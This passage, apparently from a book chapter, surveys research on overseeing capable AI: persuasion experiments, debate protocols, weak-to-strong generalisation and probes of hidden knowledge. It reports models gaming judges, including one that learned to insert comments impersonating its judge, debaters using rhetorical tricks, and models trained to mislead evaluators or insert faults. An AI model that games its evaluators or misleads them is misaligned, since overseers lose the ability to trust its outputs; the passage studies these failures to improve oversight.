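Larger systems can now persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with someone who argued for it. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could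 give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6p, and talking to an AI system raised it by 21.3p.

The systems seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

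Suppose a system convinces a judge of 80 per cent of its true claims and 20 per cent of its false ones. Her agreement then gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a claim. A more persuasive system convinces her of 95 per cent of its true claims and 90 per cent of its false ones, which gives a ratio of about 1.06. She agrees with this system nearly all the time, whether or not its claims are true, so her agreement is very weak evidence that a claim is true.

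The persuasion experiments concerned policies and donations, where there were no established correct answers, so we can't use them to measure how often an AI system would talk people out of a true belief. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the average shift in opinion due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who waited before giving her verdict might therefore be less influenced by the system, but she would still need a way to tell whether it was right.

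### A second system to find the flaws

A judge who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposes having two equally capable systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, with a reward only for the winner. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point herself.

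The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, but in some mathematical debates it is certainly true. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half:

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
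|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check the additions and notice that 15 is 3 times 5. If the range went up to $2^{100}$, the debate would take 100 rounds instead of four, and she would still test only one number at the end. Bob's task is harder because he must know which half contains the lie.

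Irving and colleagues show that perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, before a judge who can do only quick computations. A single prover can handle the same class in an interactive proof, but the judge of a debate doesn't have to toss coins, so a liar who could foresee her tosses would gain nothing. She depends instead on the opponent to expose lies. If both debaters are omniscient and want to deceive her, Bob can let the lie about 15 pass.

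Debate also becomes difficult when a liar hides one false step among many. Suppose Alice says that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Only one of these claims is false. Bob can use a quick test to find that the number isn't prime, but he can't tell which claim is false without finding the factor, and Alice may not know either.

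*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this an obfuscated argument and proposes that Bob give a probability for each claim instead of picking out the false one. If nobody can tell the 100 claims apart, he can say that each is 99 per cent likely to be true. Alice can't show that any of these figures is badly wrong unless she can find the factor herself. In theory, this removes Bob's impossible task, but it doesn't settle whether a person could follow such a debate about, say, economic policy.

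### Debates before real judges

In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple program as the judge, which could see only six pixels of each handwritten digit. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits without help, and 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose the pixels.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it. Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. It usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

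Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations for the judge.

| Judges | Right with no help | Right with one adviser | Right after a debate |
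|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that judges tend to agree more with a lone adviser as it gets stronger, which misleads them when its answer is wrong. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and Khan and colleagues found that this helped the side with the right answer more.

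The debaters in that experiment had access to facts that the judges lacked, and genuine quotations are easy to trust. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and used weaker models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the lone adviser had to argue for an answer picked at random, but such an adviser is easy to improve on because it has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the judges already had all the information, debate didn't consistently do better than letting them answer by themselves.

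Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who has all the facts but reasons less well. One model solved a coding problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. With a critic, these judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

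In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and its comments made the judge less likely to check the solution. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A judge who simply believes the critic's comments, instead of using them to decide what to check, may be no better off.

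#### People with mistaken beliefs

People often already have an opinion about a question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related claim.

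Before the debate, 41.3 per cent of judges picked the right answer, and afterwards 57.6 per cent did. Judges who heard from only one adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate helped, but judges still learned rather little, since guessing would have been right half the time. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to the more confident ones, 65.3 per cent of the groups were right, up from 45.8 per cent before the debate. Individual judges who said they were at least 85 per cent sure were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about 28 per cent of judgements were that confident.

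AI judges gained less from debate. When Carro and colleagues gave them no particular beliefs to start with, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though the fall could be chance. These models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had less room to improve. But three smaller models also became less accurate on average.

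Weak judges may find it easier to follow two systems that work through their disagreement together than two that debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this method improved on debate by 6.3 per cent on average with the weakest judges, but did slightly worse with stronger ones. The two systems may also agree on something false, and the judge would then lose the protection an opponent gives her.

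#### Debaters who exploit the judge

A debater can also win with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side padded its speeches, used needless jargon, committed logical fallacies or kept returning to the first information it had given. Overall, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent.

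The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. If both sides used the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but the danger is greater when only the liar is willing to use them.

Training might teach debaters to find such tricks, just as training on approval taught Wen and colleagues' models to mislead evaluators. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared training with and without an opponent. One model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model decided whether each answer was right. The researchers knew the right answers but used them in training only in a separate run for comparison.

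When the model was trained without an opponent, the judge gave it higher and higher marks, but its accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training it did so in about 90 per cent of cases.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers trained a critic alongside it. The model reached 74.7 per cent accuracy, against a peak of 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the researchers trained it on the right answers. More importantly, its accuracy didn't fall afterwards. Without the critic it did, and someone who has no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, because she can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

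In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, even against right answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues (2026) think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. The judge needs to know which restriction to impose, which is harder if she doesn't understand how the debaters are misleading her.

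### Pupils that outdo their teachers

A system may show that it knows more than its teacher by learning to correct the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) tested this with what they called weak-to-strong generalisation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their method:

1. Train a small model on right answers. This is the teacher, and it still makes mistakes.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train a large model, the pupil, on those labels.
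3. Train another copy of the large model on right answers to see how well it could have done.

They measured how much of the difference the pupil made up:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{pupil}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the pupil 72 per cent, and the model trained on right answers 80 per cent. The pupil has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap between the teacher and that model, or 60 per cent. A pupil that copied the teacher's answers would recover none of it.

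Strong pupils can outperform weak teachers, which *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes to the better internal representations the pupils already have. For example, if a teacher makes random slips in arithmetic, a pupil that has learned to add from other sources can recognise that the labels are mostly correct sums and ignore the slips. Burns and colleagues also tried making the large model rely more on its own predictions, to help it disagree with the teacher.

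However, if the teacher always forgets to carry, she will label 27 + 35 as 52, and the pupil may conclude that this is what she wants. More examples of the same mistake won't help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly proves, within its own mathematical model, that training on biased labels doesn't in general lead the pupil to the truth.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the pupil often did worse than its teachers on new kinds of data. They got better results by using several teachers and learning how much weight to give each one.

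A pupil that beats its teacher on examples neither has seen must have some knowledge or ability that the teacher's labels didn't supply. This is good evidence that the pupil knows more about those questions, but the researchers can tell that it did better only because they have the right answers. Without those answers, they couldn't tell whether a disagreement between pupil and teacher meant that the pupil had corrected a mistake or made a new one. Similarly, a tester who trained a being on her own best guesses might bring out knowledge she lacked without being able to tell that she had done so.

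### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine the numbers an artificial system computes on the way to an answer. They often use a probe, a small program trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether an answer is true. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to test whether language models know more facts than they express. It defines external knowledge as what a model's outputs reveal, and internal knowledge as what its internal computations reveal. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal knowledge exceeds its external knowledge.

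A single reply is a poor measure of either kind, because a model may give a different answer next time. Researchers can instead give every possible answer a score and see how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Suppose a question has one right answer and four wrong ones:

| How the researcher scores the answers | Wrong answers that score below the right one | Knowledge of this question |
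|---|---|---|
| How likely the model is to say each answer | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| A probe of the model's internal numbers | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The model in this example may often give false answers even though its internal numbers distinguish the right answer from all the wrong ones. *Inside-Out* consistently found this kind of hidden knowledge in the models it studied, to varying degrees. In an extreme case, a model had perfect internal knowledge of an answer but was very unlikely to produce it even once, however often someone asked. A person who saw only its replies would reasonably conclude that it didn't know the answer.

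Inspecting the internals of two systems may distinguish them even if they would answer every question identically. For example, one may have stored a list of answers while the other works them out, or one may be ignorant while the other conceals what it knows. This is why Shipman wanted a theory of the halting oracle's mechanism and not just a list of its successes.

To inspect a system with a probe, researchers usually have to train the probe on some questions whose answers they know, and it may not work on other questions. A powerful probe might also compute an answer that the system itself never computed. Even when researchers can extract a fact from a system, the system may not be able to use it.

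Wen and colleagues tried a probe on programs written by a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to insert faults. On their measure, which was much like the one in the table, 100 per cent meant perfect separation of good programs from bad ones and 50 per cent meant guessing. The probe scored 99.3 per cent in earlier work on that model. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned through approval training to mislead people. A probe that catches deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that nobody intended, perhaps because the model contains no clear sign that they are errors.

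Inspecting a system can sometimes set an upper limit on what it knows, which correct answers can never do. Suppose a system consists of a trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about two terabytes. If it has no outside connection, it can't store the results of 20 trillion tosses of a fair coin, because each result takes one bit and the system has only 16 trillion. An omniscient being would know every result, so the tester could rule out omniscience from the size of the system's files.
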